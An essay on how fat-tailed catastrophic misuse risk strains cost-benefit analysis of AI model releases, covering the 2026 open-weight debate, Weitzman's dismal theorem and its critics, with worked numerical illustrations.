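# Fat-Tailed Misuse Harms and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis for AI Release Decisions

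## The release decision and the sum behind it

Marginal cost-benefit analysis of an AI release compares the extra benefit of that release with the extra harm. Both are uncertain, so the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Most users of a capable AI model will each gain a little from tasks such as writing code or translating letters. A very few may try to use it for a cyberattack or a biological attack, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people. If the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its size increases, the worst cases dominate the harm side, and the total may be infinite or depend on an assumption about the worst case that no data can settle. Economists and philosophers disagree about what a decision-maker should do then, and much of the disagreement concerns one number in the sum.

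### What a developer or government chooses

A developer with a finished model can keep it in-house, give limited access to it, or publish its weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight. Under limited access, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests, sometimes after the developer has vetted them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Mythos model to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Governments can also influence the decision. The US administration asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 at release, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

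Publishing a model's weights is the only release option that nobody can reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can respond to problems by monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating the safeguards or discontinuing the model. The developer loses all of these options for every downloaded copy. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company switched both off worldwide because it could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. No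 order could switch off a model already stored on thousands of private disks.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formally models the choice between four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The welfare of each policy is its discounted stream of benefits minus expected harm, minus a one-time loss for the consequences of being unable to recall the weights. Each policy comes out best for some of the inputs Commey tries, but the results depend heavily on the range of inputs. Controlled access is best at 7.7% of the points in the narrowest range and at 32.3% in the widest. Commey takes the social value of a catastrophe as an input, which is reasonable in a study of delay but means that the hardest number has to come from outside the model.

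The choice became a public fight in July 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its announcement (Kimi, 2026) conceded that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models but reported frontier-level results, and promised the full weights by 27 July. Moonshot published them that day, as Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) confirms. The American industry had already responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which warns policymakers against premature restrictions on open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to K3's debut, though the letter never mentions Moonshot or China. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by the time Microsoft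 closed the list, including Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories also concede that released weights leave the developer's control, so the two camps are closer on the facts than the headlines suggested. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) attributes the split to how each company makes money. That explanation fits Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, better than it fits Google and OpenAI, which signed despite selling mostly closed models. The US government has not settled the matter. AsiaOne's *Trump administration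 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering a rule that would require US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, without new restrictions on that use.

### Many small gains and one large loss

The benefits that the signatories claim are real but spread across many users. Startups and universities build on a model without training one, routine tasks get cheaper, and customers keep control of their data. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, adds that local open models may be the only economical way to run phishing detection and similar defences on billions of devices. Nobody has measured the total well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic impact of open-weight models and relied on parallels such as an estimate that open-source software adds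 about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. This uncertainty is still manageable, at least on the usual picture of the benefits, because no single user's gain is big enough to change the total much, so errors about individual users largely cancel out.

Nearly all users, by contrast, cause no misuse harm. Most of those who try will fail, and almost all the expected loss comes from the few attempts that might succeed on a large scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. The median describes a typical attack fairly well but is nearly useless for estimating the expected loss. The victims may also never have used the model.

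### The marginal sum

The decision rule fits on one line:

release if ΔB > Δp × E[S] × v

ΔB is the added benefit per year and Δp is the added yearly probability of a misuse event. E[S] is the expected severity, the average number of deaths in such an event, with each possible death toll weighted by its probability. "Expected value" refers to this kind of average throughout. The last term, v, is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so v is $10 million.

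Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an attacker could do just as much with a model that is already public, Δp is close to zero, even if the new model's test results are alarming.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a misuse event that kills at least 1,000 people, with each life valued at $10 million. This case, the illustrative release, doesn't specify how far above 1,000 the death toll might go. Under a fairly mild assumption, the mean severity is about 2,000 deaths. The expected harm is then 0.1% of 2,000, or 2 deaths a year, which comes to $20 million. The benefits are 500 times larger, so the sum favours release.

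With everything else fixed, the verdict changes only when the mean severity exceeds one million deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates severities of that order. Righetti considers what would happen if AI systems in general crossed two specified capability thresholds with no further safeguards. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths. With that severity, and its added probability still at 0.1%, the illustrative release would cause 2,500 expected deaths a year, valued at $25 billion, and would fail the test.

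### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a distribution covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the probability of larger outcomes falls so fast that extremes hardly matter. Human height is the standard example, because the tallest person alive is nowhere near twice as tall as the second tallest. In a fat tail, the probability falls slowly. *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which caused $91 billion in damage, more than twice the previous US hurricane record of $41.5 billion set by Andrew (both in 2011 dollars).

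The usual model of a fat tail is a power law. If m is the size of the smallest event that counts, here 1,000 deaths, the chance that an event exceeds a larger size x is (m/x) raised to the power α. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Some writers also count the lognormal distribution as fat-tailed, though its tail falls faster than any power law. The table gives the chance that an event, once it has happened, exceeds a given multiple of m, with death tolls for the illustrative release.

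| Tail index (α) | Over 10 times the minimum (10,000 deaths) | Over 100 times (100,000 deaths) | Over 1,000 times (1 million deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |

Multiplying by the 0.1% chance of any event gives the yearly figures. At an index of 2, the release adds a one-in-a-billion chance per year of more than a million deaths. At an index of 1, it adds a one-in-a-million chance, and at 0.5, about one in 32,000. We could not plausibly gather enough experience to distinguish the first two chances.

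For an index above 1, the mean severity is αm/(α − 1). An index of 2, which is still a power law but a mild one, gives the 2,000 deaths used above. At 1.1 the mean is 11,000 deaths, at 1.01 it is 101,000, and at 1 or below it is infinite. When the index is exactly 1, for example, events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, so the band from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths contributes about 2,300 deaths to the mean, the band from 10,000 to 100,000 contributes another 2,300, and so on without end, unless the analyst sets a cap on the harm that the calculation allows.

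If the distribution of harms has a thin tail, averaging past events can estimate expected harm without any theory, because the average settles down after a modest number of events. This fails when the tail is fat, since one event can outweigh all the earlier ones. Suppose nine attacks kill 2,000 people each and a tenth kills a million. The average rises from 2,000 to 101,800, about fifty times what anyone relying on the first nine would have planned for.

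Averages from short records also tend to be too low, because short records usually lack the rare giant events. At a tail index of 2, three events in four are milder than the true mean. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) points out that at 1.15, the index behind the "eighty-twenty" rule, more than nine in ten are milder than the mean. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb fitted a tail to the record of war deaths and found that it implied a mean up to almost three times that of the recorded wars. Taleb advises in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) ignoring the observed average once the distribution is known to be of this type, and deriving the mean from the fitted tail. This is better than averaging, but it becomes unreliable where the stakes are highest, because an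 analyst who cannot distinguish an index of 1.1 from one of 1.01 cannot say whether the mean is 11,000 or 101,000.

Catastrophic AI misuse has almost no historical record from which to calculate an average or fit a distribution. Even if the illustrative release added a 0.1% annual chance of such an event, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in the following twenty years, and those years would look the same whether the mean severity was 2,000 deaths or 2 million.

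### Two things the sum takes for granted

Pricing every death at $10 million, whether the event kills a thousand people or a billion, assumes that the survivors' world stays much as it was. A disaster big enough to shrink the economy makes each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. Relative risk aversion, written η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls. In the standard formula, that value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and a 90% fall makes it worth a hundred times as much. The worst outcomes therefore count for more than their size alone implies, because they also leave the survivors poorer. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 builds on this weighting. In release decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*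 (2026), the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, though even this depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance.

The sum also treats the 0.1% as known. A bet on a fair die involves risk in the strict sense, because everyone agrees on the odds. Misuse forecasts also involve a lot of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic, once AI systems have crossed the two thresholds, runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of almost ninety. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave a narrower but still wide range of 0.1% to 3.3%. An analyst can average over such a range and calculate the sum as before, but decision theorists disagree about whether that is sensible.

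## Weitzman's case that the sum loses its footing

Martin Weitzman averaged over uncertain probabilities in this way for climate change and found that the averaging itself fattens the tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved the dismal theorem, which states that the value of protecting the future can then grow without limit, however much data the analyst has collected. The mathematics is not specific to climate change, so the theorem could apply to other catastrophes, including AI misuse, if they meet its conditions.

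### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. One representative person consumes 1 unit now and an uncertain amount C later, after all damage. Utility takes the standard power form:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), where η is relative risk aversion.

To measure the stakes, Weitzman asks how much present consumption this person would give up for one extra unit that is sure to arrive in the future. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that Y is 0 if consumption stays at today's level and about −2.3 if it falls to a tenth. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on future utility relative to present utility. The price is

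E[M] = β E[exp(−ηY)]

Since exp(−ηY) is C^(−η) written differently, the price is β times the average value of an extra unit of consumption across all possible futures. Poor futures weigh heavily in that average. At η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level, so a one-in-10,000 chance of such a fall adds as much to the price as a certainty that consumption stays where it is. When the price is high, society should give up a lot today for anything that reliably adds to future consumption. Weitzman uses this price as a stand-in for related measures that behave similarly, such as the willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe.

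Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, which measures its spread. The price is then

E[M] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

This is finite for any spread. An extra unit is worth more after a deeper fall, but in a normal distribution the probability of such a fall shrinks faster than that value grows. Economists have relied on formulas of this kind in thousands of papers on asset prices and climate.

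### When nobody knows the spread

In practice, nobody knows s, so an analyst has to estimate it from prior beliefs and a finite number of observations, n. Weitzman gives each possible spread an initial weight proportional to s^(−k), so a larger k means a stronger prior belief that the spread is small. He chose this form because it is the only one that keeps decisions from depending on the units of measurement. He loosely interprets n as the amount of evidence and k as the strength of background knowledge, and suggests thinking of each observation as the result of one scientific study.

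The analyst updates these weights on the data and averages the normal distribution over all the spreads that remain possible. The result is a Student-t distribution, the curve statisticians use for small samples:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

Here v is the variance of the observations around the mean. With a lot of data, the middle of this curve looks almost exactly like a normal distribution, but far from the middle its height falls only as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k. The data leave some probability on very large spreads, and those spreads account for nearly all the chance of an extreme outcome. Weitzman calls not knowing the distribution's parameters structural uncertainty. This uncertainty turns a thin tail into a fat one, even if no one assumed a fat tail.

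A power-law tail in the logarithm of consumption is enough to make the price infinite. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance of a fall beyond a given depth in logs shrinks with the tenth power of that depth, which is a steep decline by most standards. The table treats this power law as exact from the first row on. For easy comparison, it gives each chance relative to that of a fall to one tenth, which is set at 1.

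| Consumption falls to | Relative chance of a fall at least this deep | Worth of an extra unit (η = 2) | Chance times worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 million | 95 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 10 million billion | 9 million |

The product decreases at first but then keeps rising, because the probability shrinks as a power of the depth while the worth of an extra unit grows exponentially. An analyst who stopped at the second row would wrongly conclude that the tail hardly matters. More observations make the probability shrink faster with depth, which moves the turning point to deeper falls but never removes it.

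Weitzman credits John Geweke with the original example of the problem, in which a normal distribution turns into a Student-t and makes the expected-utility integral infinite. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, concluded that, under constant relative risk aversion, small changes in distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Weitzman extended the example from the normal distribution to almost any starting shape, including those with a limited range. For a rigorous proof, he relied on Michael Schwarz's 1999 Stanford dissertation, *Decision Making Under Extreme Uncertainty*, which shows that the averaged distribution has power-law tails of order n + k whatever the original shape.

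### A floor under consumption

An infinite price is useless for policy, so Weitzman needed some way to keep it finite. He put a floor D under consumption, the social equivalent of the starvation level below which a person dies, and set the utility of death at zero. Above the floor, utility becomes

U(C; D) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1 − η)

The level of D is hard to choose directly. Weitzman therefore derives it from a more familiar quantity, the amount people demand for accepting a risk of death. Suppose someone accepts a small probability q of dying in return for extra consumption A(q) that leaves them exactly as well off as before. The ratio of A(q) to q, as q shrinks towards zero, is λ. For an individual, this is the value of a statistical life measured in years of consumption. Weitzman applies it to a society trading consumption against the risk of its own ruin, and calls it a "VSL-like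 parameter", after the usual abbreviation for the value of a statistical life. A plainer name is the catastrophe-value parameter. Setting the gain from A(q) equal to the loss from the risk gives λ = U(1; D), and solving for the floor gives

D(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

This requires η above 1, so that a higher λ means a lower floor. At η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + λ). Estimates put the value of a statistical life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person, and λ = 100 gives a floor of about 1% of present consumption. Losing a whole civilisation presumably warrants a higher λ than losing one life per person, since it also removes everything that would have come later. With λ = 1,000, the floor drops to about 0.1%.

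The choice of λ matters a lot even when the probabilities are known. Suppose society can pay to remove a chance q = 0.5% of ruin. At η = 2, the largest share of consumption worth paying, ignoring discounting, is qλ/(1 + qλ). That share is 33% with λ = 100, 83% with λ = 1,000 (the figure Weitzman gives), and 98% with λ = 10,000. Few people would accept even 33% as a policy recommendation, but the gap between these shares is more worrying, because no experiment could establish which λ is right. We can estimate what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death from the jobs they choose and the safer cars they buy, but no society has ever bought or sold a measurable chance of its own extinction.

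### The theorem and its proof

The dismal theorem concerns what happens to the price as λ rises and the floor sinks towards zero. For any fixed amount of evidence n and any fixed strength of prior knowledge k,

E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

Weitzman writes every outcome as y = μ + sz, where z is a shock of standard size and s is its unknown spread. He then picks a negative shock z′ that has a positive chance of occurring and lets s grow. After updating on the data, the weight on a spread of size s shrinks like 1/s^(n+k). With that spread, the shock z′ makes an extra unit of consumption worth exp(−ηz′s), apart from a constant factor, which grows exponentially in s because z′ is negative. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of the weight and this value has no upper limit, and neither does the average that contains it once the floor is gone.

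The argument depends on the limits of the data. If the true spread s were enormous, the observations collected so far would all have landed close to the middle by luck. That would be unlikely, and each further observation makes it less likely, which is why n appears in the exponent. But with a finite number of observations, the probability of such luck falls only as a power of s as s grows, so the data cannot rule out large spreads.

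The result holds for any positive β, so climate economists' long-running dispute about discount rates doesn't affect it. It also doesn't depend on the power form of utility, because once the model has no floor, any utility function gives the same result if its relative risk aversion stays above some positive number at all levels of consumption. The assumption about prior weights matters more, since an analyst whose initial weight on large spreads falls faster than every power of s gets a finite limit. Weitzman replies that the size of this limit then depends on the details of the chosen prior, so the analyst has replaced one unsupported number with another. He makes much the same objection to capping utility or cutting off the distribution.

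### Why more data never settle it

Learning still helps under the theorem. For any fixed λ, more data bring the price to its true value, which may be quite ordinary. But the convergence is non-uniform, meaning that no amount of data is enough for every λ at once. However large the sample, a critic can propose a higher λ at which the answer changes, and the analyst has no evidence for rejecting it.

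The inputs determine how soon this becomes a practical problem. The next table applies Weitzman's formulas to three invented cases, with η = 2, k = 1, no discounting and a mean of zero for Y. A one-standard-deviation fall in Y leaves 82% of present consumption when the spread is 0.2 and 37% when it is 1. All prices are approximate.

| Evidence | Price if the spread were known | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
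|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observations, spread of 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 observations, spread of 1 | 7.4 | 22 | 70 | 380 |
| 100 observations, spread of 1 | 7.4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The price grows without limit as λ rises in all three cases. In the first it doubles only when λ reaches about 40 million, and in the third λ would have to exceed a billion billion before the tail dominated the price. The choice between plausible values of λ changes the answer only in the second case, where the evidence is thin and the outcomes are widely spread. Weitzman writes more generally that ordinary analysis is adequate if n + k is large relative to λ. The theorem alone therefore can't show that a particular sum is unreliable, and the analyst still has to argue that the evidence about the catastrophe is thin.

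Weitzman pooled 22 published studies of how far temperatures rise when carbon dioxide doubles and added a rough allowance for methane and carbon released by the warming itself. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". His second argument doesn't depend on them. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a fat-tailed curve and a thin-tailed curve to the same central estimates, a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and 0.00007% on the thin-tailed one, a 20,000-fold difference, even though the curves match exactly on the part of the distribution that scientists know most about.

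A fat tail in temperature makes the price grow without limit only if damage also rises steeply enough with temperature. Weitzman found that a standard economic model, stretched beyond the modest warming it was built for, put the loss from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. If that loss arrived in 200 years, it would be equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. With damage that mild, even a very fat temperature tail has almost no effect on policy. Similarly, a fat tail in the number of deaths from other catastrophes triggers the theorem only if the worst events also drive welfare towards zero.

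### How far Weitzman would take it

Weitzman warned economists against being "overawed" by the theorem into abandoning cost-benefit analysis, and equally against being "underawed" into treating λ as just another parameter to look up. How much weight the theorem deserves has to be judged case by case, depending on how far evidence and background knowledge thin the tail. He also thought expected utility, with structural uncertainty included, could explain people's dislike of unknown odds without a separate theory of ambiguity aversion.

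His practical advice was fairly modest. Simulations should include losses of 99% of consumption or more before the analyst cuts off the tail. More research money should go to studying the extremes, where knowledge is poorest, and less to refining central estimates. Economists should tell policymakers that the final number may depend on where the analyst cut the tail. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to the Yale economist William Nordhaus, Weitzman (2009) took a middle position. He would run the numbers and respect any conclusion that held up under different assumptions, but he wouldn't be surprised if few did.

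Weitzman softened his claims over time. By 2011 he was calling the infinity "a side show" and saying the real problem was that the answer was unstable. He illustrated this with a deliberately crude calculation. An American with an income of $50,000 and a statistical life worth $10 million values life at 200 years of income, so avoiding a one-in-20 chance of human extinction would be worth ten years of income. Discounting would lower that figure, and the loss of everyone at once would raise it, by amounts nobody can specify. He admitted that the example had serious flaws and offered it mainly to show how hard it is to find an upper limit.

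The same article also makes an argument about disagreement that doesn't need the theorem. If a policymaker gives even odds to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm. Weitzman compares this to a homeowner told by one adviser that fire insurance is unnecessary and by another that it is essential. The comparison is persuasive when the premium is small and known, but less persuasive as a general rule, since whoever proposes the fattest tail would win every argument, including arguments about the dangers of the proposed precaution.

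Weitzman retreated furthest in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), where he rebuilt the theorem with only two possible futures, one normal and one catastrophic, and asked how much society should pay to avoid emitting one more unit of carbon. If the probability of catastrophe falls only as a power of its depth, measured in logs, and η is above 1, the payment grows without limit as the catastrophe deepens. Weitzman called this "an absurd result" and said that something must be very wrong with the model. He suggested that the tail might not be fat in the exact sense required, that power utility might fail at near-zero consumption, or that the worst outcomes might lie so far in the future that discounting makes them negligible. He kept the result only as a "warning flag" that an analysis of a possible catastrophe has to examine the tail.

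In 2009 Weitzman derived the fat tail as a consequence of learning from limited data. In the later paper he assumes it, and admits he has no good answer for why the probabilities should take that form. The earlier proof still stands, but the change suggests that he no longer expected it to persuade anyone that real tails are fat, and that he saw the matter as an empirical question for which the data may never exist.

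### Whether the theorem reaches misuse

Weitzman's 2009 list of dangers comparable to climate change includes biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, runaway computer systems and strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touches into more of itself. Ensia's *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* has nearly the same list, with "robots" in place of computers, and says that each danger may have a fat tail. Weitzman still believed climate was the most worrying. He described this belief as perhaps "little more than raw intuition", but he gave reasons for worrying less about two of the others.

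Asteroids are the easier case because astronomers can track orbits and count past collisions, so n is high and the probability of an impact is small and fairly well known. Weitzman roughly estimates that a climate cataclysm within two centuries is thousands of times more likely than a giant asteroid impact.

For biotechnology, he considered the risk that altered genes from genetically modified crops escape into the wild. He relied on background knowledge, which the model represents as a high k. Today's wild plants are the product of millions of years of natural selection among countless mutations, so a crop bred for its usefulness to farmers is unlikely to outcompete them. Weeds that acquired modified genes had so far been only a minor nuisance, and breeders can insert terminator genes that stop a modified plant from reproducing.

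This is a reasonable argument about crops. Weitzman then applies the conclusion to "synthetic biology" as a whole, a field he feels we know much more about than climate. This doesn't follow, because in each of his three reasons he assumes that nobody wants the disaster to happen.

Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce over many generations, which is a good reason to expect an escaped crop to die out. But an attacker doesn't need an organism that lasts. One that caused a single terrible epidemic and then vanished would be enough, and evolutionary history is much weaker evidence about the worst single epidemic a person could cause on purpose. The safeguard wouldn't help either, because an attacker wouldn't install it. And the record of escaped genes is a record of accidents, from which nobody can learn how often people will try to cause harm, how skilled they will be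 or what they will choose to do.

Some of the reassurance may survive, because biology constrains malicious designers as well as careless ones. An engineered pathogen may have to be less deadly in order to spread. Such constraints would raise k for misuse too, but they would have to come from evidence about pathogens, and Weitzman offers none. Other features of misuse lower n. Attackers adapt to defences, and AI models gain new abilities every few months, so observations from five years ago describe a different process. Weitzman notes that his result applies even more strongly when the process changes over time. He also opens the paper with the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who names bioterrorism alongside abrupt global warming as a danger whose probability is unknown, but he doesn't return to bioterrorism when he later compares catastrophes.

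Weitzman lists computer systems but makes no argument about them. His 2011 phrase "runaway rogue computers" describes machines that escape control, whereas misuse involves people doing harm with machines that obey them. His ranking therefore gives no reason to think AI misuse is either more or less worrying than climate change.

Of the theorem's conditions, misuse is least likely to meet that of unlimited exposure. Weitzman accepts that tail fatness matters much less when a danger can reach only part of what a society has. Most misuse is limited in this way. A cyberattack on a bank, or even on a national power grid, leaves most of the world's consumption untouched, so ordinary damage estimates are adequate. An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of misuse that might spread worldwide. The theorem is therefore relevant to a release decision only if the model could help someone cause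 a global disaster.

For the illustrative release, the result depends on both the tail index and λ. Suppose that an event killing more than a billion people counts as the ruin of society, and that world consumption is a round $100 trillion a year. Both assumptions are invented, like the rest of the case. With a tail index of 1, the release adds a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of ruin. Removing that chance is worth $10 million a year at λ = 100 and $100 million at λ = 1,000, so the $10 billion of benefits far exceeds it in both cases. With an index of 0.5, the added chance is one in a million, and removing it is worth $10 billion at λ = 100, which equals the benefits, and $100 billion at λ = 1,000. These values do not include deaths in smaller disasters.

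## The reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis survives

Weitzman's critics mostly accept his mathematics but object to his conclusion, because an infinite price on the first unit of protection doesn't determine how much protection to buy. William Nordhaus, an early critic whose DICE model is probably the best known in climate economics, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. If the critics are right, a developer can go on weighing benefits against harms even when nobody knows how bad the worst harm could be. They are right about only some releases, depending on how each release changes the tail.

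### Moving the cutoff outwards

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, classifies problems by how much the chosen policy changes when the analysis includes rarer events. In his example, a town has to decide how close to a fault line people may build. The planners first consider every earthquake with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and they ban building within 100 metres of the fault. Then they redo the analysis with rarer earthquakes included, down to a chance of 0.1% a year, then 0.01%, and so on.

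If the ban stays at about 100 metres, he calls this tail irrelevance. Under weak tail dominance, accounting for rarer earthquakes moves the line much farther back, but it eventually settles. Under strong tail dominance, the line moves to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, so the planners have no best rule. The dismal theorem describes only strong tail dominance. Weak tail dominance does not threaten cost-benefit analysis in principle, but it can be nearly as troublesome in practice because the planners still need good estimates for earthquakes that nobody has recorded.

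To find out when strong dominance occurs, Nordhaus keeps Weitzman's utility function but simplifies the distribution. He assumes that the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Utility near zero behaves like c^(1−η), and multiplying it by the density gives c^(k+1−η). The area under a curve of this kind, all the way down to zero, is finite only if the exponent is greater than −1. Marginal utility, the worth of an extra unit of consumption, behaves like c^(−η), which makes its condition stricter by one:

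expected utility is finite if 2 + k − η > 0

expected marginal utility is finite if 1 + k − η > 0

| Relative risk aversion (η) | k | Expected utility | Expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | finite | finite |
| 3 | 1.5 | finite | infinite |
| 3.5 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

At η = 3 and k = 1.5, society's prospects have a finite value, yet Weitzman's price for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Nordhaus concludes that a fat tail produces the dismal result only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high.

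Nordhaus's distribution has a much thinner tail than Weitzman's, however. Nordhaus applies the power law to consumption itself, whereas Weitzman's learning argument produces a power law in the logarithm of consumption, with a tail so fat that the price is infinite for any positive η. Weitzman (2011) still agrees with Nordhaus that no single ingredient is enough. In his account, the result depends on the tail of the logarithm of total welfare loss, which the probabilities, the damage, risk aversion and discounting determine together. The two economists disagree about how fat that tail is in reality.

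Nordhaus collected data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and fitted a power law to the declines over ten-year periods. The estimated exponent is 4.22 for declines of more than about 15%, but only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, he calculates that η would have to be at least 4 for the price to be infinite, a value higher than economists normally observe.

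This overstates the margin of safety. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from the cumulative distribution, where it is one higher than the k in his density, so an exponent of 3 gives a threshold of η = 3. The estimate for the worst declines gives a threshold of about 2.4, less than one standard error above the value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. Nordhaus also acknowledges that overlapping time periods make his standard errors too small. His data also cover only national disasters, in which people can receive aid or emigrate, whereas a worldwide disaster would leave nobody outside to help. The data support his modest conclusion that he had found no "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance, but they don't rule out such dominance.

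### An infinite price and a finite best amount

Nordhaus's better argument is that the theorem doesn't include policy. Weitzman calculates the value of a small, certain addition to future consumption, but he doesn't model what society could do about the danger or how much difference it would make. In a model that includes policy, the tail can dominate expected welfare and still have little effect on which policy is best, as with an asteroid that no spending could deflect. If the loss is a separate term in welfare that policy doesn't change, it cancels out when the analyst compares levels of spending.

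John Horowitz and Andreas Lange make the point precisely. In *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (2014) they show that, wherever Weitzman's price is the right measure, society should still devote only a finite amount to protection. Let a be the share of present consumption that society gives up, and suppose that every unit it gives up reaches the future for certain. The best a satisfies

U′(1 − a) = β E[U′(C + a)]

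The left side is the value of the last unit of consumption to people today, and the right side is its discounted value to people in the future. When a is zero, the right side may be infinite. But once society transfers something, the future has at least a, so an extra unit is worth at most a^(−η). If η is 2 and society has transferred 1% of its consumption, the limit is 10,000, however fat the tail. The left side rises towards infinity as present consumption falls to zero. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one transfer between nothing and everything. That transfer is never more than half of today's consumption, because a future that has received half is at least as rich as the present.

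The economist Larry Karp restated Horowitz and Lange's argument and illustrated it with a two-outcome gamble. The next table works through such a gamble with invented probabilities. Future consumption either equals today's or, with a small probability, falls to zero. There is no discounting, and η is 2. The price of the first unit is infinite in every row.

| Chance that future consumption is zero | Best share of present consumption to transfer |
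|---|---|
| 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.6% |

These amounts are all finite, and the analyst can calculate them without a cap or a floor. They are still large for such small chances, because when the probability falls a thousandfold, from 0.1% to one in a million, the best transfer falls only tenfold.

Karp also used his example to question the claim that catastrophic risk makes discounting unimportant. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reports that Karp found the best transfer about as sensitive to the discount rate on future utility as to the probability of catastrophe. Similarly, in the table's 1% case, discounting future utility at 1% a year for a century lowers the best transfer from 13% to just under 7%, and cutting the chance of catastrophe to a tenth of its value has nearly the same effect.

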